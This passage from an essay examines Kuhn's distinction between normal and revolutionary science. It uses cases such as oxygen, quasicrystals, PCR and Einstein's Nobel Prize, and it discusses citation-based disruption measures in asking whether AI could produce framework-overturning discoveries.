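# Whether Nobel-level scientific breakthroughs differ in kind from normal science, and whether AI could produce them

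## What did Kuhn mean by normal and revolutionary science?

AI systems can now solve many scientific problems that people have already defined, but people disagree about how much further this ability extends. Some argue that AI can solve puzzles within a framework scientists already accept but cannot make the greatest discoveries, which overturn the framework. Others reply that people once claimed similar limits for machines in chess, and machines surpassed them. The terms of this debate come from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn had nearly finished a doctorate in theoretical physics when he helped teach a course on older science to students outside the sciences, which led him to become a historian. He wrote the book for an encyclopedia with strict space limits, called it an essay, and acknowledged that it was schematic.

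Kuhn was arguing against the textbook picture of science, in which each generation adds facts and laws to a growing stockpile. He thought that historians who looked closely at the record kept running into questions that seem easy under this picture but have no good answer, such as when oxygen was discovered.

### The cycle

Kuhn's account starts with the paradigm, which is the set of theories, model solutions, methods and standards that a scientific community shares. A field gets its first paradigm when an achievement is impressive enough to draw researchers away from competing schools and leaves them many problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* gave the study of light its first paradigm. Before Newton, one school thought light was particles given off by bodies, another thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and every author had to start again from the foundations.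 Eighteenth-century physicists could assume that light consisted of particles and look for the pressure those particles should exert.

Normal science is research that solves problems inside a framework the researchers do not question, and most scientists spend almost all their time on it. They measure the quantities that matter to the theory, improve the agreement between theory and observation, and work out what the theory implies where its founders left it vague. This work takes skill. Newton never needed the value of the constant in his law of gravitation, and a century passed before anyone built apparatus that could determine it. Euler, Lagrange, Laplace and Gauss did some of their most brilliant work on improving the match between Newton's theory and astronomical observations.

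Kuhn called such problems puzzles because they resemble jigsaws and crosswords. The solver can assume that a solution exists, so pieces drawn at random from two different jigsaw boxes are not a puzzle, however much someone wants the picture. There are also rules about what counts as a solution. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, physicists derived a motion for the moon's perigee (the point of its orbit nearest the earth) that was only half the observed value. Some proposed altering the inverse square law, which would have changed the rules, but few took the idea very seriously. In 1750 Clairaut showed that the mathematics had been wrong and that Newton's law could stand. While a paradigm holds, a failure like this counts against the scientist rather than the theory. The researcher is like a chess player, who tries out different moves without testing the rules of chess.

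An anomaly is a result that should not occur if the accepted framework is right. Every theory has some, and scientists mostly leave them for later. Kuhn thought this was sensible, because anyone who stopped to examine each one would get little done. Astronomers, for example, knew of a discrepancy in Mercury's motion for a long time without seriously doubting Newton. Kuhn had no general rule for which anomalies come to matter. An anomaly may matter because it calls a basic principle of the theory into question, because it gets in the way of something practical like the calendar, or because it has resisted solution for too long.

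When an anomaly starts to look like more than another puzzle, the field enters a crisis. More of its eminent people work on the problem, each modifies the theory a little differently, and eventually they no longer quite agree on what the theory is. They try experiments just to see what will happen, and they turn to philosophy, which they normally avoid. A few months before Werner Heisenberg's paper pointed the way to a new quantum mechanics, Wolfgang Pauli wrote to a friend that he wished he had been a film comedian and had never heard of physics. Often scientists eventually solve the problem within the old paradigm, or they leave it for a later generation. Otherwise somebody proposes a new paradigm, and scientists begin to fight over it.

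Revolutionary science replaces a field's framework, or paradigm, including some of its concepts, problems and standards. An episode counts as a revolution only if the old and new paradigms are incompatible. Kuhn argued that they usually are, because a theory that resolves an anomaly must somewhere make a different prediction from its predecessor, and the two theories cannot both be right. A community therefore has to give up some of what it accepted in order to advance. It does so only when it has a replacement, because abandoning one paradigm without adopting another would mean no longer doing science. Afterwards, supporters of the new paradigm write the textbooks that students learn from, and normal science resumes under the new rules.

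### From phlogiston to oxygen

The chemical revolution of the late eighteenth century went through all of these stages. Chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that combustible materials supposedly contained and released as they burned. This paradigm was useful because chemists could use it to explain a range of observations. As Kuhn pointed out, it explained why metals are much more alike than their ores, since each metal was thought to be a different earth combined with the same phlogiston. It also explained why air shrinks when something burns in a closed vessel, because they thought the released phlogiston made the air less elastic.

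Chemists did a great deal of good normal science under the phlogiston theory. Until 1756 nearly all of them thought that air was the only gas. That year Joseph Black showed that "fixed air" (carbon dioxide) differed consistently from ordinary air, and Henry Cavendish, Joseph Priestley and Carl Scheele then developed ways of telling gases apart. All of them believed in phlogiston and often designed their experiments around it. To test the "goodness" of air, chemists routinely mixed two volumes of a sample with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured the remaining gas. Ordinary air left one volume, while polluted air and, so far as anyone knew, every other gas left more.

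The phlogiston theory ran into trouble partly because chemists discovered so many new gases that nobody could apply it to them consistently. Another problem was that metals gain weight when roasted, although the theory held that they lose phlogiston. A few Islamic chemists had known this long before, but it bothered hardly anyone, because a reaction that could change a substance's colour and texture might as well change its weight. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Kuhn argues that the weight gain, which Lavoisier gets credit for explaining, became a problem to solve only under the methods and rules that chemists learned around his time. By then they routinely used the balance and caught the gases that their reactions produced, and Newton's theory had led them to treat weight as a measure of the quantity of matter. The weight gain became an anomaly partly because chemists found more cases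 of it and partly because their expectations had changed.

Kuhn estimated that by the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the phlogiston theory as chemists working on gases. To explain why metals gain weight when roasted, one version gave phlogiston negative weight, and another had particles of fire enter the metal as the phlogiston left. This was a crisis in Kuhn's sense. Late in 1772, Antoine Lavoisier deposited a sealed note with the secretary of the French Academy, recording his conviction that burning bodies absorb part of the atmosphere.

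Other people had already collected the gas Lavoisier needed, or were about to. Priestley obtained it in 1774 and took it for nitrous oxide. In 1775 he decided it was common air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, and called it "dephlogisticated air". The standard test, which mixed two volumes of a gas with one of nitric oxide, misled both him and Lavoisier because oxygen left a residue close enough to one volume to pass for ordinary air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found almost no gas left. In 1775 Lavoisier still described the gas as air itself, only purer. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct substance and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, and the theory of combustion he built on it reorganised chemistry.

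Kuhn thought that asking who discovered oxygen was misguided, because discovering a new kind of thing means recognising both that it exists and what it is, and different people can do these years apart. Even Lavoisier believed until his death that oxygen was a "principle of acidity" that became a gas by combining with caloric, the supposed matter of heat.

Nearly all chemists decided within a decade that Lavoisier's theory fitted the facts better, though Priestley never accepted it. The normal science that followed had different objects. Lavoisier's successors saw a compound where Priestley had seen a simple earth, and they counted metals among the simple substances. Some old tests were no longer useful. Phlogiston chemists had explained why metals are so much alike, but nineteenth-century chemists had no way to ask that question. It returned, with new answers, in the twentieth century.

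### The essential tension

None of the chemists who brought on this crisis had set out to do so. In Kuhn's account, normal science generally does not aim at novelty and at first tends to suppress it, yet he argued that it is remarkably effective at bringing novelty about. Researchers can tell that something has gone wrong only if they know rather precisely what should have happened, and that precision comes from years of building instruments and refining measurements for purposes that took the paradigm for granted. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 during an ordinary study of cathode rays, when a screen some distance from his shielded apparatus glowed unexpectedly. At least one other investigator had seen that glow but had not recognized its significance.

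Kuhn used a psychological experiment that Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman had published in 1949 as a small model of the process. They showed people playing cards very briefly, then for gradually longer times. Some of the cards were false, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. At short exposures, people identified the false cards as ordinary ones without hesitation. At longer exposures they grew uneasy, and then most of them saw what was wrong, sometimes quite suddenly. After that, they had little difficulty with other false cards. A few never managed it. Even at forty times the average exposure needed to recognize normal cards, they still misnamed more than a tenth of the false ones. Kuhn granted that experiments like this are only suggestive. Glimpsing a card is very different from weeks of controlled observation, and the result doesn't show that a trained scientist at an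 instrument is subject to the same effect.

Kuhn thought scientists' reluctance to abandon a theory was useful. If astronomers had dropped Newton's law over the moon's motion, they would have lost a good theory because of an error in the algebra. Since scientists don't give up theories easily, the anomalies that eventually persuade them to are ones that reach the core of what they know. In a 1959 conference paper, Kuhn used the phrase "the essential tension" to describe how good scientists commit themselves to a tradition but must occasionally tolerate living in a world that no longer fits it. If he was right, a machine that did only normal science, but very precisely, would already supply part of what revolutions need. Someone or something would still have to take an anomaly seriously, even though scientists usually blame the equipment and are usually right.

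### Incommensurability, and what happened to "mass"

People who hold rival paradigms have difficulty comparing their theories because they do not fully share a language or standards of comparison. Kuhn called this incommensurability. The term comes from geometry, where the side and the hypotenuse of an isosceles right triangle are incommensurable because no unit of length, however small, goes into both a whole number of times. In a later passage, reprinted in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Kuhn*, Kuhn explained that he had meant there was no common language into which both theories could be fully translated.

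The word "mass" is a good test, because physicists commonly regard Newton's mechanics as a special case of Einstein's, and the terms of a special case ought to translate. Kuhn went through the supposed derivation of Newton's laws from Einstein's. It starts with the laws of relativity and adds the condition that (v/c)² is much smaller than 1, where v is the speed of a body and c the speed of light. For example, the momentum of a body in Einstein's theory is mv/√(1 − v²/c²). For an airliner, the square root differs from 1 by less than one part in a trillion, so the momentum is almost exactly Newton's mv. Treating the other laws in the same way gives a set of equations identical in form to Newton's.

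Kuhn objected that the equations derived from Einstein's theory for low speeds are still not Newton's laws, because the m in them is Einstein's. Newtonian mass is conserved, while Einsteinian mass is convertible with energy. Physicists can measure the two in the same way at low speeds, but they remain different quantities. Reading the derived equations as Newton's therefore gives his words a meaning that nobody could have given them before Einstein.

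Less follows from this than some of Kuhn's readers have supposed. The derivation does explain why Newton's laws work for cars, as Kuhn granted, and it would be odd to say that physicists before and after 1905 could not understand each other's measurements. John Nerst, a reader quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On Kuhn*, argues that concepts differ by degrees, that real paradigms overlap, and that people constantly move pieces from one to another. In his view, the drastic conclusions hold only for paradigms sealed off from each other, which hardly exist. Kuhn's own wording allows for this, since he described communication across a revolution as partial. The problem of differing standards seems harder to dismiss. Many natural philosophers rejected Newton's dynamics because, unlike Aristotle's and Descartes's theories, it gave no cause for the attraction between bodies, and they could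 not settle by measurement whether a theory of motion has to give one.

### What the Postscript changed

Critics complained that Kuhn used "paradigm" for too many things, and in his 1969 postscript to the second edition he separated two meanings of the word. One was the disciplinary matrix, the whole set of things that members of a scientific community share. The university course notes *Overview & Questions on Thomas Kuhn's 1969 Postscript* list among its parts a stock of common beliefs and "symbolic generalizations", which are formulas that the group treats as laws but more often as definitions. The matrix also includes shared values, such as a preference for accurate predictions. Revolutions are hard to start partly because they tend to call the definitions into question. Kuhn had remarked in 1962 that convinced Newtonians treated Newton's second law much like a truth of logic that no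 observation could refute.

Kuhn's other meaning of "paradigm" was the exemplar, a solved problem from which students learn to solve others. He considered this the newest and least understood idea in the book. A student may know that force equals mass times acceleration and still be unable to do the exercises at the end of the chapter, because the formula takes one form for a falling stone and another for a pendulum. By working through examples, the student learns to see how a new problem resembles an old one without needing a stated rule. Scientists with different training see different resemblances. *Highlights From The Comments On Kuhn* quotes Kuhn's story of an investigator who asked a chemist and a physicist whether a single helium atom is a molecule. The chemist said yes, because it behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases. The physicist said no, because it has no molecular spectrum.

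For the question about AI, the most important correction is that revolutions can be small. The book's most prominent examples, Copernicus, Newton, Lavoisier and Einstein, give the impression that revolutions are vast and come perhaps once in a century. In the Postscript, Kuhn allowed that the community undergoing one may consist of perhaps fewer than twenty-five people, and that scientists outside it may see nothing revolutionary in the change. He had hinted at this in the original text. X-rays shook physicists who worked with cathode rays, because their own apparatus might have been giving off an unknown radiation for years and they would have to repeat finished work. Astronomers, Kuhn noted, could accept the rays as a mere addition to knowledge. On this reading revolutions are fairly common, so the prediction that no machine will ever produce one is much bolder than it first sounds. The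 line between normal and revolutionary work also becomes less clear, and some critics, including the microbiologists Casadevall and Fang in *Revolutionary Science* (2016), think it can be difficult to draw at all.

### Three ways to differ in kind

Revolutionary science could differ in kind from normal science in its results (what the work changes), its reasoning (how someone thought of it) or its reception (how a community comes to accept it). People arguing about AI tend to switch between these differences, and Kuhn asserted some of them more confidently than others.

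Kuhn clearly asserted that normal and revolutionary science differ in their results. Normal science extends a framework, while revolutionary science replaces it. The replacement brings losses and changes in meaning, as it did for the chemists and physicists.

Kuhn asserted just as firmly that normal and revolutionary science are received differently. In normal science, scientists use shared standards to settle whether a puzzle has been solved. During a revolution they disagree about the standards themselves, each side argues from its own paradigm, and there is, as Kuhn put it, no standard higher than "the assent of the relevant community". He compared the change of allegiance to a conversion. Copernicus won few converts for almost a century after his death. Arguments still count for a great deal, and the most effective claim that proponents of a new paradigm can make is that they have solved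 the problems that brought the old one to crisis. In later work Kuhn listed five criteria that scientists share when they choose between theories, though he denied that the criteria dictate a choice.

Kuhn was much less definite about reasoning. Some passages suggest a special mental act. He wrote that crises end through something sudden and unstructured, like the moment when a drawing of a duck starts to look like a rabbit, and that normal science cannot correct a paradigm. He cited scientists who spoke of lightning flashes and of solutions that came in sleep, but such testimony describes how it felt to have the idea and is poor evidence of what produced it. He said that how an individual invents a new way of ordering the data is inscrutable and may always be, and he left much of the study of research in a crisis to psychologists. He observed that the inventors are almost always young or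 new to the field and attributed this to their weak attachment to the old rules, but he admitted in a footnote that nobody had studied the matter systematically.

Anyone who infers from Kuhn that AI cannot make revolutions is assuming something he left open, that revolutions take more than ordinary reasoning. One can accept everything he said about results and reception and still suspect that ordinary reasoning is enough when someone with little stake in the old rules applies it to a field in crisis, though Kuhn's book doesn't establish that either.

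Most of the AI systems at issue belong to a few types, which people often combine. A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of writing to predict text one fragment at a time, and usually trained further to follow instructions and reason in steps before it answers. It learns most of what it can do from examples, with few explicit rules, as physics students do in Kuhn's account of exemplars. An agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. Over many steps, an agent can search the literature, run code or operate laboratory equipment. Other systems search by generating many candidates, such as programs, proofs or molecules, scoring each one automatically, and producing variations on the best. A language model often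 proposes the candidates. Somebody has to decide beforehand what earns a high score, so these systems start with something close to a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, a problem with rules for what counts as a solution. An agent can work from a much vaguer instruction, and its design alone does not determine whether it will ever question the framework in which it received the task.

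## Are Nobel Prize discoveries revolutions in Kuhn's sense?

Many Nobel Prizes rewarded important discoveries that left the accepted framework in place, and some rewarded important discoveries that made scientists replace much of it. A discovery's importance is therefore separate from how much of the framework it replaces, although people who ask whether AI could make a Nobel-level discovery often have in mind one that overturns a framework.

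### What the prize rewards

In his 1895 will, Alfred Nobel left money for prizes to people who had "conferred the greatest benefit to humankind". The science prizes were for the most important "discovery or invention" in physics, "discovery or improvement" in chemistry, and discovery in physiology or medicine. None of these criteria requires a new theory or the defeat of an old one. The will also left out whole sciences. There is no Nobel Prize for geology, even though geologists replaced their framework in the 1960s, when they accepted that the continents move.

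Albert Einstein's prize is the best-known case of a committee preferring a discovery to a framework. By 1922 physicists had nominated him for relativity many times, and observations of a solar eclipse in 1919 had supported his prediction of how much the sun bends starlight. But the Nobel committee for physics was unconvinced. One member, Allvar Gullstrand, an expert on the optics of the eye, had written a report arguing that the evidence for relativity was weak, and members who valued precise experiments hesitated to call such a theory a discovery. The theoretical physicist Carl Wilhelm Oseen proposed rewarding Einstein for the law of the photoelectric effect instead. In November 1922 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave him the 1921 physics prize, which it had held over.

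In the photoelectric effect, light falling on a metal knocks electrons out of it. Einstein's law is E = hf − W, where E is the maximum energy of an escaping electron, f is the frequency of the light, h is Planck's constant and W is the energy an electron needs to escape from the metal. Brighter light frees more electrons but doesn't give any of them more energy. Robert Millikan spent years testing the equation and found that it held. But Einstein had derived it in 1905 by assuming that light comes in separate packets of energy, which contradicted the accepted wave theory. Millikan, like most physicists at the time, did not believe in the packets. The Academy could reward the law without taking a side on them, so Einstein won for the part of a revolutionary paper that experimenters could measure.

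### From a predicted particle to a new framework

The 2013 physics prize is near the bottom of Kuhn's scale. In 1964 François Englert and Robert Brout, and separately Peter Higgs, proposed a mechanism by which elementary particles could have mass, and it implied a particle that nobody had seen. Physicists built the mechanism into the standard model, their theory of the known particles, and in 2012 two teams at the CERN laboratory found the predicted particle, the Higgs boson. This was an enormous piece of normal science, and physicists would have had much more to rethink if the particle did not exist.

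The Higgs mechanism, proposed in 1964, may have been more revolutionary than the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. In *Geometric Signatures of Conceptual Reorganization*, Ntounis, Schwartzman and colleagues (2026) include the mechanism among five historical cases, alongside special relativity. They used language software to place scientific papers in a space where texts on similar subjects lie close together. They then removed the papers about one concept and measured how much the arrangement of the remaining concepts changed in the years before the concept emerged and in the years after. The contrast between the two periods was larger for the Higgs mechanism than for any of nine related concepts. This is weak evidence of a revolution in Kuhn's sense, because a concept can reorganise a literature without contradicting anything in it, and the Higgs mechanism extended a kind of theory that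 physicists already used.

Kary Mullis shared the 1993 chemistry prize for the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying a chosen stretch of DNA. A technician heats the DNA until its two strands separate, then cools it so that short synthetic pieces called primers attach at the ends of the stretch. An enzyme then builds new strands from the primers. Each cycle can double the number of copies, so thirty cycles can make about a billion. Biologists did not have to give up any beliefs about DNA to use PCR, or any beliefs about proteins to use AlphaFold, the program for predicting protein structures that earned its developers half of the 2024 chemistry prize.

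Casadevall and Fang nevertheless count PCR as a revolution, because they define a revolution as a conceptual or technological breakthrough that launches a new field and greatly influences others, whether or not it replaces anything. PCR qualifies because it made forensic DNA analysis possible and gave archaeologists and anthropologists a new tool. They don't count the discovery of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme with which some viruses copy RNA into DNA, because it belonged to an established field, molecular biology, and had little effect on distant ones. David Baltimore and Howard Temin shared the 1975 prize in medicine for that discovery, which contradicted most biologists' belief that genetic information passes from DNA to RNA and not back. By Kuhn's definition, reverse transcriptase ranks above PCR, though not very high, since biologists could accept it by adding an arrow from RNA to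 DNA to their diagram of how genetic information flows.

Quasicrystals required a larger change. Crystallographers held that the atoms in a crystal form a pattern that repeats at regular intervals. Such a pattern can look the same after a half, a third, a quarter or a sixth of a turn, but never after a fifth or a tenth, for much the same reason that regular hexagons can tile a floor and regular pentagons leave gaps. In April 1982 Dan Shechtman examined an alloy of aluminium and manganese whose diffraction pattern had sharp spots, a sign of order, arranged with the forbidden tenfold symmetry. He checked whether several ordinary crystals had grown together, which was the obvious explanation, and found no sign of them. The head of his research group asked him to leave the group, his paper did not appear until 1984, and Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, rejected the claim for the rest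 of his life. In 1992 the International Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal to no longer require a repeating pattern, and Shechtman received the chemistry prize in 2011. This resembles the small revolutions that Kuhn allowed for in his Postscript, because crystallographers gave up part of the meaning of their central term while most other scientists carried on as before.

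Quantum theory ranks high on both scales. Max Planck won the 1918 physics prize for the discovery of energy quanta, and Werner Heisenberg won the 1932 prize for the creation of quantum mechanics, so the Academy was willing to reward a framework by name. Physicists gave up the assumption that a particle always has an exact position and momentum, and accepted a theory that usually predicts only probabilities.

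Casadevall and Fang list 25 scientific revolutions. Fifteen date from the 1880s or later, and the list marks 13 of these as having won a Nobel Prize. The exceptions are continental drift and the discovery that life has three basic domains. The 13 include relativity, although Einstein's citation did not mention it. A revolution in a field that has a prize will therefore probably win one, at least on their broad definition of a revolution. But committees have awarded the three science prizes more than three hundred times, so most prizes must have gone to work that was not revolutionary, even if the list misses many revolutions. Johannes Fibiger, for example, won for the mistaken claim that a worm causes stomach cancer.

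### Measuring disruption by citations

Placing prizes on a scale like this takes judgement, which some researchers have tried to replace with a calculation. The disruption index, also called the CD index, measures whether later papers cite a work instead of its predecessors or together with them. It uses three counts of later papers. F is the number that cite the work but none of its references, B is the number that cite the work and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the work.

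Disruption index = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The index runs from −1 to 1. Suppose that 50 later papers cite only the new work, 10 cite it together with its references, and 40 cite only the references. The index is (50 − 10)/100 = 0.4. If instead 10 papers cite only the new work and 50 cite it together with its references, the index is −0.4, and the work counts as consolidating what came before. Now suppose that, in the first example, one of the references is so popular that 1,940 later papers, rather than 40, cite only the references. The index falls to 40/2,000 = 0.02, although the same 60 papers cite the new work in the same way.

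Two papers that led to Nobel Prizes have disruptiveness indices of opposite sign. James Watson and Francis Crick described the double helix of DNA in 1953. In 1965, Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham published a practical method for calculating how electrons behave in atoms and solids, and Kohn shared the 1998 chemistry prize for the theory behind it. Five years after publication, Watson and Crick's paper had an index of 0.62, while Kohn and Sham's had −0.22. These values come from the 2023 analysis of millions of papers that Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) defend in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. Most scientists who cited the double helix no longer needed earlier models of DNA, such as Pauling's triple helix, whereas Kohn and Sham had relied on theorems that later authors kept citing.

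The comparison is less informative than it looks. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) explains that the index fails when two papers together make up one breakthrough. Later authors tend to cite both papers. If one of the pair also cites the other, the index counts these authors as still depending on older work, and in an extreme case a single citation can move a paper's score from 1 to −1. Kohn and Sham's paper cites Kohn's own 1964 paper, which contained the theorems, so the gap between the two prizes may partly reflect how Kohn divided his work into papers.

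Kohn's theory still belongs low on Kuhn's scale because it takes quantum mechanics for granted and makes it easier to use, but the index cannot detect this. The high value for the double helix has a similar problem. The double helix defeated Pauling's triple helix, a rival answer to the same puzzle, but it did not replace the framework in which both were proposed, and citations look the same in either case.

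Evidence on Nobel papers as a group is mixed. Park and colleagues report an average disruption index of 0.131 for Nobel-winning papers and 0.040 for papers in general, so the winners are more disruptive on average but still much closer to 0 than to 1. Kim and colleagues examined 302 Nobel papers and found that, after accounting for citation counts, a paper's rank on the index did not significantly help predict whether it had won a prize, while its citation count helped a great deal. When they shuffled the citations at random but kept each paper's number of references and citations the same, the Nobel papers mostly kept their high ranks, so much of their apparent disruption was a by-product of those two numbers. An alternative measure that Kim and colleagues developed did help predict prizes. It uses the wider citation network to estimate how far the works that build on a paper have moved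 from the works it built on.

Wu, Wang and Evans made the disruption index popular in 2019, when they reported that small teams tend to produce more disruptive papers than large ones. In *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index*, Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers have since used the index to identify revolutions without adequately checking that it does. Some studies found Nobel papers highly disruptive, while others found them no more disruptive than the median paper in a comparison group. Methods papers can also score high without changing anyone's theory. Bornmann and colleagues plan to ask about 18,000 immunologists which papers revolutionised their field and compare the answers with the index. They expect around 500 replies, a response rate below 3%. They also suggest that scientists may keep citing a defeated paradigm to contrast it with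 the new one, which would lower the scores of revolutionary papers.

A dispute about the data makes high scores harder to trust. Park, Leahey and Funk reported in 2023 that papers and patents had become steadily less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a fault in the plotting software had left 972,161 papers with an index of exactly 1 out of the published histograms. The averages had included these papers, and without them the decline for papers almost disappeared. In a second database, 97% of the papers that scored 1 had no recorded references. If a paper has no recorded references, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so B and R are both zero and the index is F/F = 1 once a later paper cites the paper itself. Holst and colleagues looked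 up 100 such papers and found that 93 had references that the database had missed. They concluded that the decline mostly reflected improvements in record-keeping.

Park and colleagues replied that the problem was the database their critics had used, which included 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 children's books by Dr. Seuss. Their own database contained 48 of the 100 papers and had recorded references for 45 of them. When they left out every paper without references, they still found a decline of about 15 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They objected to excluding such papers as a rule because some founding papers cite nothing, including the one in which Dennis Gabor introduced holography, for which he later won the physics prize. Their reply makes a real decline more plausible than it seemed after the critique, though its size depends heavily on how records without references are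 treated. A perfect score alone can't identify a revolution, because it can come from a founding paper, a missing reference list or a children's book.

### Can importance make up for a lack of novelty?

Citation counts and disruption seem largely separate. In physics and computer science, the most-cited papers tend to be less disruptive, according to *Breaking down the relationship between disruption scores and citation counts*. Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues (2026), in *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?*, therefore combined the disruption index with measures of impact and novelty, and applied the combination to 4.7 million American patents granted between 1982 and 2015. They measured impact by the citations a patent received in its first five years, and novelty by the number of new keyword combinations in its text. Within each industry, the three measures hardly correlated.

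They first turned each measure into a rank between 0 and 1, so that 0.9 means that a patent scores at least as high as 90% of the patents in its industry. Then they combined the three ranks with a generalised mean:

D = (a₁g₁^σ + a₂g₂^σ + a₃g₃^σ)^(1/σ)

Here g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the ranks for impact, novelty and disruption, and the weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ add up to 1. The exponent σ determines how far a high rank can make up for a low one. If σ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average, and a widely cited patent can score well despite little novelty. As σ becomes more negative, the result approaches the lowest of the three ranks.

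To find out which σ fits real breakthroughs, Ashouri and colleagues compared 105 patents belonging to members of the National Inventors Hall of Fame with a random sample of patents. The best estimates of σ were so negative that D was practically the same as a patent's lowest rank among impact, novelty and disruption. A high rank on one measure could not make up for a low rank on another. For example, a patent for a "lab on a chip", a device that handles tiny chemical samples, ranked at 0.999 for impact but only 0.13 for disruption, so its D was 0.13.

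The PCR patent ranked at 0.989 for impact, 0.973 for disruption and 0.806 for novelty. An equally weighted average would be 0.92, but its D is 0.806, the same as its novelty score. This is well inside the top tenth of all patents but below the stricter threshold of 0.90, which only about one patent in 400 reaches. The history fits the lower novelty score. Casadevall and Fang note that other scientists had published the idea of copying DNA with synthetic primers more than a decade earlier, and that the method became practical only because someone had isolated a heat-resistant enzyme from a microorganism.

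We can't treat D as a measure of revolutions in Kuhn's sense, because calibrating it against the Hall of Fame mainly identifies what celebrated inventions have in common. The Hall of Fame honours inventions that benefited society and advanced technology, which is close to what Nobel asked for in his will. The sample is also small, and it excludes theories like quantum mechanics, which can't be patented. The low correlations are still useful evidence, whatever D measures. If importance and disruption were the same thing, highly cited patents would usually be the disruptive ones, and they are not.

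### Does science throw its discoveries away?

A more basic objection to Kuhn is that scientists rarely replace major discoveries, methods or fields. Krauss (2024), in *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts*, examined more than 750 major discoveries, including all those that won Nobel Prizes, and found that scientists had abandoned only 1% of them. No major method or instrument, such as chromatography, had completely gone out of use, and neither had any major field, such as chemistry. Krauss concludes that science is mostly cumulative.

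Kuhn claimed that an older paradigm is replaced, in whole or in part, by one that is incompatible with it. These numbers count against a different, popular idea, that science periodically starts again from nothing. The chemical revolution would hardly count as a revolution by Krauss's criteria, because chemistry survived as a field, chemists kept using balances, and the gas that Priestley and Lavoisier studied is still in the textbooks. But chemists gave up the theory that had organised their work. Newton's mechanics would also count as surviving, because engineers use it every day, but Kuhn argued that the meaning of "mass" had changed.

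The sample is also biased towards claims that have lasted, because it is a list of great discoveries and Nobel committees often wait decades until a result is secure. A fairer test of Kuhn would start with what scientists believed just before each discovery and count how much of it they had to give up. Krauss's result still shows that the most complete losses are rare, which makes it harder to treat them as a normal consequence of a Nobel-level discovery.

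### Where revolutions come from

Kuhn also claimed that revolutions begin with anomalies, which lead to a crisis and then to a new paradigm. Casadevall and Fang looked for this sequence in their 25 cases and found no common structure. The discoveries of viruses and prions fit the sequence well, because observations accumulated that existing ideas could not explain. The theory of natural selection synthesized a huge amount of descriptive work on species, and no crisis seems to have prompted it. The transistor came from an industrial effort to improve on vacuum tubes. Mullis said the idea for PCR came to him on a night drive in California.

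Casadevall and Fang's most detailed case is the double helix. Several groups were trying to find a structure for DNA that agreed with X-ray images and with chemical facts, particularly the proportions of DNA's building blocks, the bases. This was a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, and there was no crisis. Pauling published first, but his three-stranded model conflicted with the chemistry. Watson was using the wrong chemical forms of the bases until Jerry Donohue, a chemist who shared his office, corrected him. Maurice Wilkins showed Watson and Crick Rosalind Franklin's unpublished X-ray data. Casadevall and Fang think another group would almost certainly have found the structure if Watson and Crick had not.

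They infer from cases like this that revolutionary and normal science do not differ fundamentally, since nobody can tell them apart at the moment of discovery. This doesn't follow for results, because two discoveries can differ greatly in what they will change even if nobody knows it yet. The argument is stronger for reasoning, because Watson and Crick worked on the same puzzle as their rivals with similar techniques. A defender of Kuhn could answer that the double helix solved a puzzle and was therefore never a revolution in his sense. That may well be right, but then one of the most important biological discoveries of the twentieth century was normal science, and a machine capable only of normal science might have made it.

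## Does a revolution take a different kind of thinking?

Kuhn left open how a scientist arrives at a new framework. Many people who doubt that AI could produce one believe that doing so takes something other than ordinary reasoning, and the philosopher Karl Popper supplied part of their case. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he separated having an idea from testing it. Testing relies on logic, because a theory implies predictions and a false prediction counts against the theory. But Popper thought no logical method produces new ideas, and he left the question of how people get them to psychologists.

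Popper's view doesn't by itself favour humans over machines. If an idea's origin has no bearing on its merit, scientists can test a machine's guess like any other. But there are far too many possible theories for blind guessing to find a good one, so successful theorists must be doing something better. People disagree about what that is.

### From experience to axioms

In a 1952 letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, Albert Einstein sketched how scientists form and test theories. A line at the bottom stands for experience. Above it are the axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory, from which a scientist deduces particular statements to compare with experience. A curved arrow rises from experience to the axioms. Einstein held that no logical path leads from experience to the axioms and that scientists reach them by an intuitive jump. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that people often call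 this jump abduction.

Abduction is inference to a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who introduced the term, distinguished three kinds of inference by which of three things, a rule, a case or a result, is inferred from the other two. Suppose the rule is that a large unseen planet pulls its neighbours off their calculated paths, the case is that such a planet lies beyond Uranus, and the result is that Uranus strays from its path. Deduction goes from the rule and the case to the result, which must be true if the rule and the case are. Induction goes from cases and results to the rule. An astronomer who kept finding that planets with large unseen neighbours strayed would infer that such planets generally do, although the next one might not.

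Abduction goes from the rule and the result to the case. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier inferred from the motion of Uranus that another planet existed and calculated its position. Observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. In 1859 he used the same reasoning to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by an unseen body closer to the sun. Astronomers looked for this planet, Vulcan, for decades, but it does not exist.

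Both of Le Verrier's abductions were normal science, since he kept Newton's law and added an object each time. Einstein changed the law, so the jump in his sketch can't simply be abduction as Peirce described it. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, therefore widens the definition of abduction to include inferring a new rule.

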